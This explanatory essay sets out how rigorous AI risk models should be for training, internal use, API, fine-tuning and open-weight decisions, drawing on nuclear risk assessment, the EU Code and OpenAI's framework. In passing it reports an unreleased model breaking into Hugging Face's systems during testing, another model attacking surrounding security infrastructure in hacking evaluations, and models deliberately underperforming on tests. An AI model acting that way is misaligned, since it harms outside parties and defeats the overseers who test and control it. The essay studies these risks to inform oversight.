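# Matching the rigor of risk models to AI development and deployment decisions

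## What it means to grade a risk model, and which AI decisions are at issue

A company that builds advanced AI models has to decide, at several points in each model's life, whether to keep training it, let its own staff work with it, sell access to it, or publish it outright. For some of those decisions, the company will have an estimate of how much harm the model might do, and it needs to know how good that estimate must be before acting on it. Nuclear engineers settle the same question for reactors with graded requirements for the analysis behind a decision. AI developers have adopted no equivalent, so every scheme for matching the quality of the analysis to the decision is still a proposal for AI.

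The estimate comes from a risk model, a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into mapping the causal path from hazard to harm and then quantifying it. Shortening "risk model" to "model" would be confusing, because "model" alone in this field usually means the AI.

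### One scenario in four steps

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a simple case of misuse. A moderately resourced criminal group attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses an AI model to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening something harmful. The paper gives no probabilities for this case, so the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

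| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group obtains working malware | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| An employee opens the message and runs the malware | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The malware locks the firm's files before anyone stops it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The firm has no usable backup and suffers a serious loss | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that all four happen, per attempt | 0.012 | 0.0288 |
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
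| Serious losses per year | 12 | about 58 |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of the whole chain succeeding is the product of the four. If a serious loss costs a firm $200,000 on average, yearly damage rises from $2.4 million to about $11.5 million. The 12 losses that would happen anyway are the baseline risk, and the 46 or so that the AI model adds are the change in risk. The total nearly quintuples because the AI model makes attacks both more frequent and more likely to succeed, even though neither the number of attempts nor any of the four step probabilities more than doubles between the columns.

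Now suppose the evidence for the phishing step is poor and can only place the true figure between 0.1 and 0.6. The yearly total then lies between 19 and 115 losses. If the company has decided to tolerate up to 100 added losses a year, its central estimate of 46 added losses is well below the limit, but the top of the range is 103, so the company can't tell whether it is within the limit. With a limit of 1,000, the same poor evidence would have been adequate. Whether an estimate is good enough therefore depends on the decision the company means to make with it.

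A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the fullest kind of risk model. It lists accident scenarios and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) counts an analysis as a PRA only if it also contains certain technical elements, including an analysis of what can start an accident, an analysis of human error and a method for estimating each parameter. The ransomware table would fall well short of this standard because it covers one scenario, which somebody picked because it was easy to explain, and nobody searched for the others. A reactor analyst would treat it as one path through an event tree, a diagram that starts from an initiating event, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. To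 get the probability at a branch, the analyst may draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the component faults and human errors that could have caused it.

How much of this applies to AI is open to dispute. As Jackson and colleagues point out, nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how their systems fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model that people use for almost anything. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that an engineer can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but can't do the same with a neural network. The paper's method keeps the structure of PRA but drops the precise probabilities. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind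 each choice. An assessor using this method would report the ransomware case as "tens of serious losses a year", which is about as precise as the invented numbers justify.

### Risk, rigor and safeguards

People who argue about AI risk often confuse the size of the risk, the quality of the analysis and the strength of the safeguards. In the example, the size of the risk is 58 losses a year. One analyst could reach that figure in an afternoon by guessing. A team could reach the same figure after months of testing the model, interviewing specialists, studying incident records and submitting the work to an independent reviewer. The team's analysis would be more rigorous, even though the size of the risk is the same. Rigor also doesn't imply that the risk is low, since a thorough analysis may well find that it is alarmingly high.

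Safeguards change the inputs to the calculation. If the developer adds a filter that blocks many requests for malicious code, and the probability in the first row falls from 0.8 to 0.6, yearly losses fall from 58 to 43. But somebody has to show that the filter works that well against people who are trying to get around it. A developer can have strong safeguards but weak evidence about them, or the reverse. Ziosi and colleagues give a reason for caution, citing a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies.

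A rigor tier is a defined level of scope, detail, evidence and review that a risk model must meet. It is a grade for the analysis rather than a direct measure of the size of the risk, so a developer cannot move up a tier by adding filters.

Nuclear engineers already have grades of this kind, called "capability categories", in the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes jointly with the American Nuclear Society. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysis in a higher category is broader and more detailed, uses more information from the particular plant in place of generic data, and represents the plant's response more realistically. The grades apply to individual requirements, so a single probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can earn a higher category for one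 part and a lower one for another. The current edition has two categories. Category II corresponds to good current practice, and NRC staff expect it to be acceptable for most applications, according to the agency's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

The same attributes fit the ransomware example fairly well. The level of detail depends on whether "obtains working malware" stays a single number or is split into writing the code, testing it and getting it past antivirus software. The counterpart of plant specificity is whether the phishing figure comes from trials with this AI model or from a published study of a different one. As for realism, an analyst who has no good phishing data could enter 1.0, as if every employee always opened the message, which gives 192 losses a year. This is a bounding analysis, a simple calculation with deliberately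 pessimistic assumptions. If the other rows are sound, it would be enough to show that the risk is below a limit of 1,000, but it couldn't show whether the risk is below a limit of 100.

The nuclear term "capability category" may confuse AI readers, because it describes the risk analysis rather than what an AI model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer's own policy requires safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that leading developers currently rely on such thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but apply them differently. In Meta's 2025 framework, reaching a threshold could lead to outcomes such as stopping development. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, each further level of ability triggered stricter safety and security measures. Those levels set the required safeguards, which would be the same whether a developer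 tested for each level carefully or carelessly.

### The five decisions

The earliest of the decisions is whether to continue a training run. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, over a long computation. The developer may test intermediate versions, find a worrying ability, and have to decide whether to go on.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or run research. A company's own staff often use its most advanced systems before anyone else does. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to deploy models internally than about how they decide to release them publicly. They also note that some researchers suspect companies largely lack their own rules for internal deployment.

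In a public API (application programming interface) release, outside customers' programs send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning access also lets customers train the hosted model on their own data, while the developer keeps the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can run and modify the model on their own machines.

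| Decision | Who can reach the model | What the developer can still observe | Can the developer undo the step? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a training run | The developer's training and testing staff | The whole process, including test results on intermediate versions | Yes: it can stop the run and delete the weights |
| Internal deployment | Employees, and the automated agents they set to work | All use, provided the company logs it | Mostly: it can withdraw the model, but the model's code and actions remain |
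| Public API release | Anyone who can open an account | Requests and replies, within privacy limits, but not what users do with the replies | In part: it can cut off access, but it cannot recall past replies |
| Fine-tuning access | Customers, who can also change how the model behaves | The customers' training data, as well as requests and replies | In part: it can delete the altered versions, but it cannot recall past replies |
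| Open-weight release | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Very little beyond download counts and what users choose to publish | No: copies stay in circulation |

The column on observation describes what a developer could see, which may be much more than it looks at. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and poorly standardized. Undoing a step, which the last column covers, stops further use but does not repair harm that has already happened. If someone steals the weights of a model that the developer never meant to publish, the developer cannot take that copy back, even if its own decision could otherwise be undone.

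Companies don't always move through the rows in order. A company can publish weights without ever selling API access, or offer fine-tuning to a few vetted customers while the public gets only the standard version. Gradual and gated releases fall between these rows. The rows also aren't strictly ordered from safe to dangerous, since a model in internal use may be more capable than anything the company has released.

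What the analyst has to model does change from row to row. Jackson and colleagues argue that most assessments should cover the whole AI system, including tools and interfaces. The same weights can be part of very different systems. For example, the filter that brought the ransomware figure down to 43 runs on the developer's servers, so it protects the API. Once the weights are public, anyone running a copy can leave the filter out, and the figure goes back to about 58. Safeguards inside the weights may not last either. Methods exist for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but Ziosi and colleagues report that determined users can often restore it, including by fine-tuning. Even a careful risk model for the API release could therefore be quite wrong about fine-tuning access.

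### What the rules leave open

Current rules call for risk assessment but leave the method largely undefined. Jackson and colleagues find this in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers signed in connection with the Seoul AI summit. Even the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "state of the art" methods, does not define them, and experts have not agreed on a definition. Developers therefore know that they must assess risk but have little guidance on when an assessment is good enough for a particular decision.

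There are four competing views on how to fill that gap. The first is that each stage should have its own required level of rigor, so that publishing weights, for example, would always require a more thorough risk model than opening an API. The second is that rigor should depend on how much the decision rests on the estimate, so a developer with strong independent grounds for going ahead could use a rougher analysis. The third is that decisions should be judged by the change in risk, which in the example is the 46 added losses rather than the full 58. The NRC similarly treats an added core damage frequency below one in a million per reactor per year as very small. The fourth is that numerical limits for AI can't be trusted at all, and that decisions should be based on safeguards and judgment backed by argument.

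They disagree on three questions. The first is whether training and internal use need less rigor than release, since the model is easier to monitor and withdraw at that stage but may also be the most capable one in existence. The second is whether rigor should increase from API release to fine-tuning access to open weights, as the developer has less control. The third is whether limits on the change in risk can work for AI at all if nobody can estimate the baseline with much confidence.

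## The view that each stage should have its own required level of rigor

Under this view, each decision has a required level of rigor, and the developer must complete a risk analysis that meets it before acting. The developer can't lower the requirement based on its own opinion of how dangerous the model is.

### Why a fixed ladder appeals

The same mistake does more harm at later stages. Suppose that the company in the ransomware example expects 46 added losses a year when the true figure is 103. If it sells access through an API, it might notice the error after three months and withdraw the model, by which time attackers have caused about 26 added losses. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw them. If attackers then keep using their copies for three years, they cause about 309 added losses, twelve times as many. (Both periods are illustrative.) During internal use, the error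 would hardly matter, because the criminal group couldn't reach the model without stealing the weights or recruiting an employee.

Requiring a set level of rigor at each stage also avoids a circularity. A company that decides how carefully to analyze a risk by first guessing its size will do too little analysis whenever it guesses too low, and a thin analysis is unlikely to correct the guess. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the chief scientist's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Monitoring is a safeguard rather than an analysis, but the same reasoning applies, because a requirement tied to the activity would have held regardless of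 what anyone expected of the model.

Fixed tiers would also let companies plan ahead. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, suggests at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most model evaluations. A company that needs outside evaluators may spend another 20 business days advertising for them. If it learns its tier only when early results come in, it may find out a week before launch that it needs two more months.

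This would also make auditing easier. Auditors can check whether a company has published a model's weights, and they can compare a list of required analyses with what the company has on file. A duty to do an "appropriate" analysis is much harder to audit. The Code uses that word throughout, and it means little more than suitable and necessary for the purpose.

A fixed rule also makes commercial pressure easier to resist. Staff who think the analysis is too weak usually have to object shortly before a launch, when their colleagues have customers waiting. If the rule is flexible, they must win an argument about how much analysis this particular model deserves. A fixed rule instead requires the people who want to launch to argue for changing it, which is harder to do quietly.

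OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, contains a flexible clause of the kind that worries people who want a required level of rigor for each stage. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first assess that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise, and it would make that judgment after a rival's launch, when commercial pressure is greatest.

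### Two levels of assessment in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice already has the beginnings of a graded system, with two levels of assessment. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

The lower level applies throughout a model's life. At "trigger points", the company runs lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce its answers) or affordances (the tools and systems the model can use). For instance, a company could commit to testing every month, each time training compute doubles, when the model passes from the training team to the rest of the staff, and when it first gets a web browser. The company chooses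 its own trigger points but must describe and justify them in its written safety framework.

The upper level is a full assessment, which the company must complete at least before it places the model on the market. The company identifies the risks, analyzes each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any earlier work that still holds. The company may have to widen its assessment or carry out the full one earlier if the lighter tests or reports of serious incidents give it reason to.

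Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for model tests within the full assessment, and is the closest thing in the Code to a rigor tier. Results must be sound within the test, a fair guide to behavior outside it, and reproducible. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skillfully as the attackers they are worried about, which can mean fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Testing teams need relevant expertise (three years of work in the field is one suggested qualification) and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent evaluators must also run tests, unless the company has searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is similar enough to one that has already passed.

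In the ransomware example, this would rule out taking the 0.8 in the first row from a standard set of coding questions. The team would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse and testers at least as good as the criminal group at getting malware out of it.

But Appendix 3 covers only tests of the AI model, not other parts of the risk model, such as how often employees open phishing messages or whether firms keep usable backups. For those parts, the Code requires only that methods be at least "state of the art". Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both probability and severity, but the estimate can be qualitative, such as a score of "moderate" or a position in a matrix like "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The company must justify its estimate and explain its assumptions in a report to the EU's AI Office, but the Code doesn't specify how much work must support a score of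 "moderate".

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory judges whether risks are acceptable using "systemic risk tiers" that it sets in advance. These tiers grade the danger rather than the rigor of the analysis. The signatory must define them by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or somebody gets around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with development, market placement or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. It therefore needs that finding even to continue training, though apparently it can rely on lighter evidence at that point, since the full assessment isn't due until release.

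The European Commission's Code in effect sets one level of rigor for everything before release and another for all three kinds of release. After the first release, a company must repeat the full assessment before it puts a deliberately changed model on the market, if the change materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. Such changes can include further training, access to more tools and a material change in how people use the model. Opening fine-tuning access or publishing the weights would very likely qualify, because the Code lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk. However, the company itself decides whether a change qualifies, and the second assessment has to meet the same standard as the first.

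### Thresholds in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's framework, now in its second version, bases its requirements on what a model can do and uses the stage to decide when they apply. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical brings a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

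A High model needs suitable security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model.

Requirements can also arise between those points. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal deployment. Offering fine-tuning access or releasing the weights can reopen the review. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its testers may have to fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

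| Decision | EU Code | OpenAI's framework, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a training run | Lighter tests at points the company chooses; it may go on only if it finds the risks acceptable | Review of an intermediate version if forecasts suggest severe risk before release; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Internal deployment | The same lighter tests | Review of agents that substantially advance the frontier; at High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use |
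| Public API release | Full assessment, with tests to the Appendix 3 standard | Automated tests of every covered model; at High, sufficient safeguards |
| Fine-tuning access | New full assessment if the change materially undermines the reasons for finding the risks acceptable | New review if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Open-weight release | Full assessment if this is the first release; otherwise as for fine-tuning access | As for fine-tuning access, with tests that can include fine-tuning |

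OpenAI also has two grades of testing. Every covered model goes through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests that estimate whether it has crossed a threshold. "Deep Dives" add slower work such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and third-party assessments. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, asks for a Deep Dive when it wants more evidence, so the higher grade depends on the panel's judgment rather than on the stage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, criticizes the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, which leaves the document short of a real commitment. That criticism seems right, because "sufficiently minimize" describes the result OpenAI wants without specifying how strong the evidence for it must be.

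The second version of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and appears to be the latest. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal duties, but it still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. At the end of September it was still working on new rules for training.

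This delay matters to the case for a ladder because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release two days later. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work in the meantime and had set out the safeguards against malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself that it thought such a model needed. That may well satisfy the duty to specify safeguards. But the company worked out much of what its highest level required while the first model to reach it was waiting for release, which is what supporters of fixed tiers want to prevent.

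OpenAI has since moved toward a fixed requirement for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the details. Another staff member looks for flaws in the documentation and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

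The requirement covers any frontier reinforcement learning run, so a team can't avoid it by arguing that its run looks harmless. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

### Triggers in US rules

The main US rules apply mostly when a model is released. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For internal use, the developer has a lighter duty to periodically send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. A decision to continue training doesn't trigger a separate assessment. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to comply with this law, similarly applies to models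 that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also imposed its main duties at deployment. A large developer had to have a written safety protocol before deploying a model, and could not deploy it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

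At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reported in October 2026. This framework is also triggered by release. It would give officials time to examine a model, but it sets no requirement for how good the developer's own risk model has to be.

### What a full ladder might look like

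Giving each stage its own required level of rigor would mean separating the stages that current rules combine, and setting requirements for the risk model as well as the tests. The table below is an illustrative proposal that no regulator or developer has adopted.

| Tier and decision | Scope | Evidence | Uncertainty analysis | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Continuing a training run | Harm that could start inside the company: escape from the test environment, theft of the weights, dangerous abilities likely to appear before the next check | Automated tests at fixed intervals of compute; records of the run so far | A bounding analysis, with a list of findings that would stop the run | None as a rule; a colleague outside the training team writes a dissent |
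| 2. Internal deployment | Tier 1, plus sabotage, misuse by staff and errors by automated agents | Tests with the tools and permissions that staff will actually give the model; logs from a small trial | High and low values for each step of the main scenarios | An outside assessor reads the analysis and inspects a sample of logs |
| 3. Public API release | A systematic search for misuse and accident scenarios | Tests to the Appendix 3 standard; attacks on the filters by skilled people | Ranges for every input, carried through to the total | Independent evaluators repeat the most important tests |
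| 4. Fine-tuning access | Tier 3, on the assumption that some customers will try to train the safeguards away | Fine-tuning attacks with a realistic attacker's budget; tests of how well the company screens customers' data | Tier 3, plus a separate estimate of how long the safeguards last | Independent evaluators run their own fine-tuning attacks |
| 5. Open-weight release | Every scenario without the developer's filters or monitoring, over the years in which copies stay in use | Tier 4, plus trials with human participants where tests leave a large gap | Tier 4, plus an allowance for better tools and methods; the decision must hold at the pessimistic end | An independent panel reviews the whole risk model and publishes its findings before release |

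The ransomware example shows what a higher tier would mean in practice. Poor evidence about phishing left the estimate of added losses anywhere from 7 to 103 a year. If the limit were 100, a company at tier 3 would have to report that whole range, but it might still go ahead on its central estimate of 46 if it could monitor for problems and withdraw the model. At tier 5, the decision would have to hold at the top of the range, which is just over the limit, so the company would have to run a phishing trial to narrow the range or keep the weights private.

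Under the ladder, outside review would start at tier 2, earlier than current rules generally require. This may be feasible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organizations that test or study AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site on its premises. The pilot includes conflict-of-interest disclosures, a dispute process, and waiting periods before publication. But four assessors at one company are a small start, and every developer on the ladder would be competing for the same few specialists.

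Some inputs would be hard to estimate with any amount of effort. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. If a tier required a range for every input, companies would have to produce numbers for manipulation that nobody could defend. A sensible set of tiers would let an analyst record that no good estimate exists, and would specify in advance whether that blocks the release.

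### Different models, same stage

The weakness of a ladder is that the stage is a poor guide to the danger. A company publishing the weights of a small model, weaker than many already in circulation, would have to produce a tier 5 analysis, while a company training the most capable model in the world would need only tier 1.

Even two models from the same company at the same stage can differ a great deal. *Path to Astra* compares OpenAI's Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, where both had a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests when instructed to develop exploits, and Astra never did. These tests ran without the safeguards that protect the released products, so they don't describe normal use. Astra was also considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol at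 finding and exploiting security flaws. On this evidence, an analyst with limited time might concentrate on unauthorized actions for GPT-5.6 Sol and on deliberate misuse for Astra, but a ladder based only on stage would require the same analysis of both.

Unneeded analysis of harmless releases wastes money and takes up time that specialists could spend on dangerous ones. People may also stop taking the exercise seriously if it always produces the same answer. The EU Code was evidently written with this problem in mind, since one of its principles is that the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk at each point in the model's life. That principle is hard to reconcile with a purely fixed level of rigor for each stage.

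### Disputes over what stage a model has reached

Developers could also relabel a stage. They might call a release to 50,000 customers a "research preview", count contractors and partner companies as internal users, or release a substantially new model as an update to an old one. Some of the ambiguity is innocent, as with OpenAI's plan to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first and then widen access for defensive work. That kind of gradual release doesn't fit neatly into tier 2 or tier 3. SB 53's definition of deployment excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The exception makes sense for genuine testing, but it gives companies a reason to describe more of their users as testers.

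A list of stages can also leave one out. The Hugging Face breach happened while agents were running a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's August account, its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover all training runs and other uses of models with tools. The illustrative ladder above has no row for evaluating an unreleased model, which is neither a decision to continue training nor a deployment in the ordinary sense. The underestimate behind the incident is a good argument for fixed tiers, but the incident counts partly against them, because a rule for each stage helps only if someone has thought to list the stage.

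Defining the tiers by facts instead of names would remove much of this difficulty. Tier 3 could begin when more than a set number of people outside the company can send the model requests, whatever the company calls those people. Tier 4 could begin when anyone outside can alter the weights, and tier 5 when the company deliberately lets a copy leave its control. Any run in which a model can execute code near an internet connection could need at least tier 2, whether the company regards it as training, testing or use. The EU Code already lets companies define its trigger points by user access and affordances, but the companies write those definitions themselves. In OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which is part of the company, has the final say on whether an ambiguous case is covered. For outsiders to be able to enforce the tiers, someone outside the company would need to make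 that decision.

### Minimums with rules for escalation

Supporters can answer much of the complaint about differing models by treating each stage's tier as a minimum that specified findings would raise. Astra would have started training at tier 1. Once OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at Critical, the requirement could have risen to tier 3, with independent evaluators and full ranges, while the model was still on the company's own servers.

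Current rules contain parts of this approach. Under the European Commission's text, worrying results from a lighter test can lead to a full assessment at any time. OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on both the activity and the model's level of ability, covering all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then added a further requirement for Astra that covers every use of the model with tools.

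Escalation does little to help the weak open model, because it can only raise the required rigor. Supporters could lower the minimum for models clearly behind what is already available, but developers would then argue about what counts as clearly behind, and a fixed ladder was meant to prevent such arguments. Supporters could also set all the minimums low and rely on escalation to catch the dangerous cases. But the lower the minimums are, the more the required rigor depends on the findings that trigger escalation rather than on the model's stage.

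Those findings would come from the lower tiers, where the tests are weakest. The EU Code requires companies to guard against underperformance by the model in the full assessment, but lighter-touch evaluations need not follow Appendix 3, so a company can decide whether a full assessment is needed using tests that lack this protection. A model that hid an ability, or did badly because nobody gave it the right tools, would stay in the lowest tier. Better automated tests would help, but a lighter test will always miss some of what a more thorough one finds.

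It would help more to change the default so that a model moves up a tier unless the cheaper tests give good grounds for keeping it where it is. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. A ladder could make this a general rule. Many frontier models would then move up early, and developers would complain about the cost with some justification. They would still have to show why a particular model could safely stay at a lower tier, and "good grounds" would need a definition clear enough to withstand pressure in the week before a launch.

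## The view that rigor should follow how much the decision rests on the estimate

The same estimate can be a minor consideration in one decision and almost the entire case for another, so there may be no single definition of good grounds for keeping a model at a lower tier. On this view, a company should set the required rigor for each decision according to how much that decision depends on the estimate being right.

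The principle comes from nuclear regulation. A US plant operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its license terms, for example to test certain valves less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how the operator can support its request with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Under section C.2.3, the more the decision relies on the PRA's results, the more the NRC requires of the PRA. The operator can do less risk analysis if the change would lower the risk or barely raise it, if the decision can rest mainly on conventional engineering arguments, or if added precautions make a convincing case that any increase in risk would be very small. In every case, the operator has to justify its choice of method.

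NRC staff generally decide a request on engineering analysis alone, without a PRA, if it fits positions they have already approved. But if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, the NRC asks for risk information even if the plant had not planned to supply any.

### What the NRC grades

The guide lists four aspects of a PRA that should match its role in the decision. The right-hand column shows how each might apply to the ransomware example.

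| Aspect | For a reactor | For the ransomware example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Which causes of accidents the PRA covers, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, and which operating states, such as full power or shutdown | Which attackers and kinds of attack it covers, and whether the AI model only answers questions or also runs programs |
| Level of detail | Enough detail to trace how the proposed change would affect the risk | A separate phishing step, if the company wants to know what a phishing filter would achieve |
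| Technical elements | Correct methods and reasonable assumptions in each component analysis | A documented and defensible method for estimating each probability |
| Plant representation | A match with the plant as it actually stands and runs, including earlier changes | A match with the version, filters and tools that customers will actually get |

Gaps in a risk model are acceptable if they wouldn't affect the decision. A nuclear plant that has never modeled accidents during shutdown can cover them with a qualitative argument, provided it shows that they wouldn't change how the result compares with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidelines. If they might, and the NRC has endorsed a standard for probabilistic risk assessment in that operating state, the plant needs an assessment that meets the standard. AI developers could already use qualitative arguments to show that a gap wouldn't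 change a decision. But AI has no endorsed standards for risk assessment, so a company that finds a gap that might change a decision has no agreed method for filling it.

Category II is the default for the technical elements because it reflects methods that the industry generally accepts and that documented analyses have shown to be sound. A common default also saves work. Each plant keeps a general analysis, called a base PRA, that it uses for many decisions. Qualified peer reviewers check it against the standard. According to the NRC's guide on acceptability, agency staff can then concentrate on the base PRA's key assumptions and any relevant problems the peer reviewers found, instead of reviewing the whole analysis in depth for each request.

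The default can change from one requirement to the next, because different requests draw on different parts of the PRA. Sandia, a US national laboratory, hosts a list of the agency's clarifications to the standard, and one of them gives the order of work. The analyst determines how much each group of hazards matters to the request, identifies the relevant parts of the PRA, and then decides which category each requirement in those parts has to meet. A plant that wants to test some valves less often might need unusually good data on how those valves fail, while a rough treatment of an unrelated pump would do. (Plants could go above Category II when the agency wrote the guide, because the 2009 edition of the standard still had a third category.)

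An AI developer could similarly keep one base risk model for each AI model, have outsiders review it, and improve particular inputs when a decision depends on them. This would avoid much of the repeated analysis that a ladder requires, while still giving auditors a default to check against.

### How close the result is to the limit

The required depth also depends on how far the result falls below the NRC's acceptance guideline, which indicates how much risk or added risk the agency will normally accept. If the result is very small compared with the guideline, a simple bounding analysis may be enough. As the result approaches the guideline, the NRC expects more detail and more analysis of uncertainty, and it reviews the request more closely.

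When an estimate is near the limit, the way an analyst combines uncertain inputs can determine whether it falls above or below. The NRC compares its guidelines with the mean of the possible results, and multiplying the means of the inputs doesn't always give that mean. Suppose that two steps in an attack depend on the same unknown skill of an AI model. Either both have a probability of 0.1 or both have a probability of 0.5, and the analyst considers the two cases equally likely. Each step has a mean probability of 0.3, and multiplying those means gives a 0.09 chance that both succeed. But the true chance is either 0.01 or 0.25, with a mean of 0.13, which is 44% higher.

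A plant can skip this calculation if it shows that the shared input doesn't matter to the decision. AI developers may find that harder to show. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping the malware avoid detection, yet most current risk models treat such inputs as independent.

The plant must also check whether its conclusion holds under reasonable alternative assumptions. The NRC considers an alternative reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it is at least as well founded as the assumption it would replace, so the plant doesn't have to test every conceivable assumption. This definition would help less with AI, where specialists often disagree about which assumptions are well founded.

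If the analysis is still too weak, the plant's operator can limit the change so that it doesn't affect the operating states or accident causes that the PRA leaves out, or introduce it gradually. AI companies can limit a release too, but it is harder for them to prevent uses they haven't analyzed. For example, a company that hasn't studied what its model could do with tools can offer a version that only returns text, but a customer can still write a program that runs the text as commands.

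### The same principle in AI rules and research

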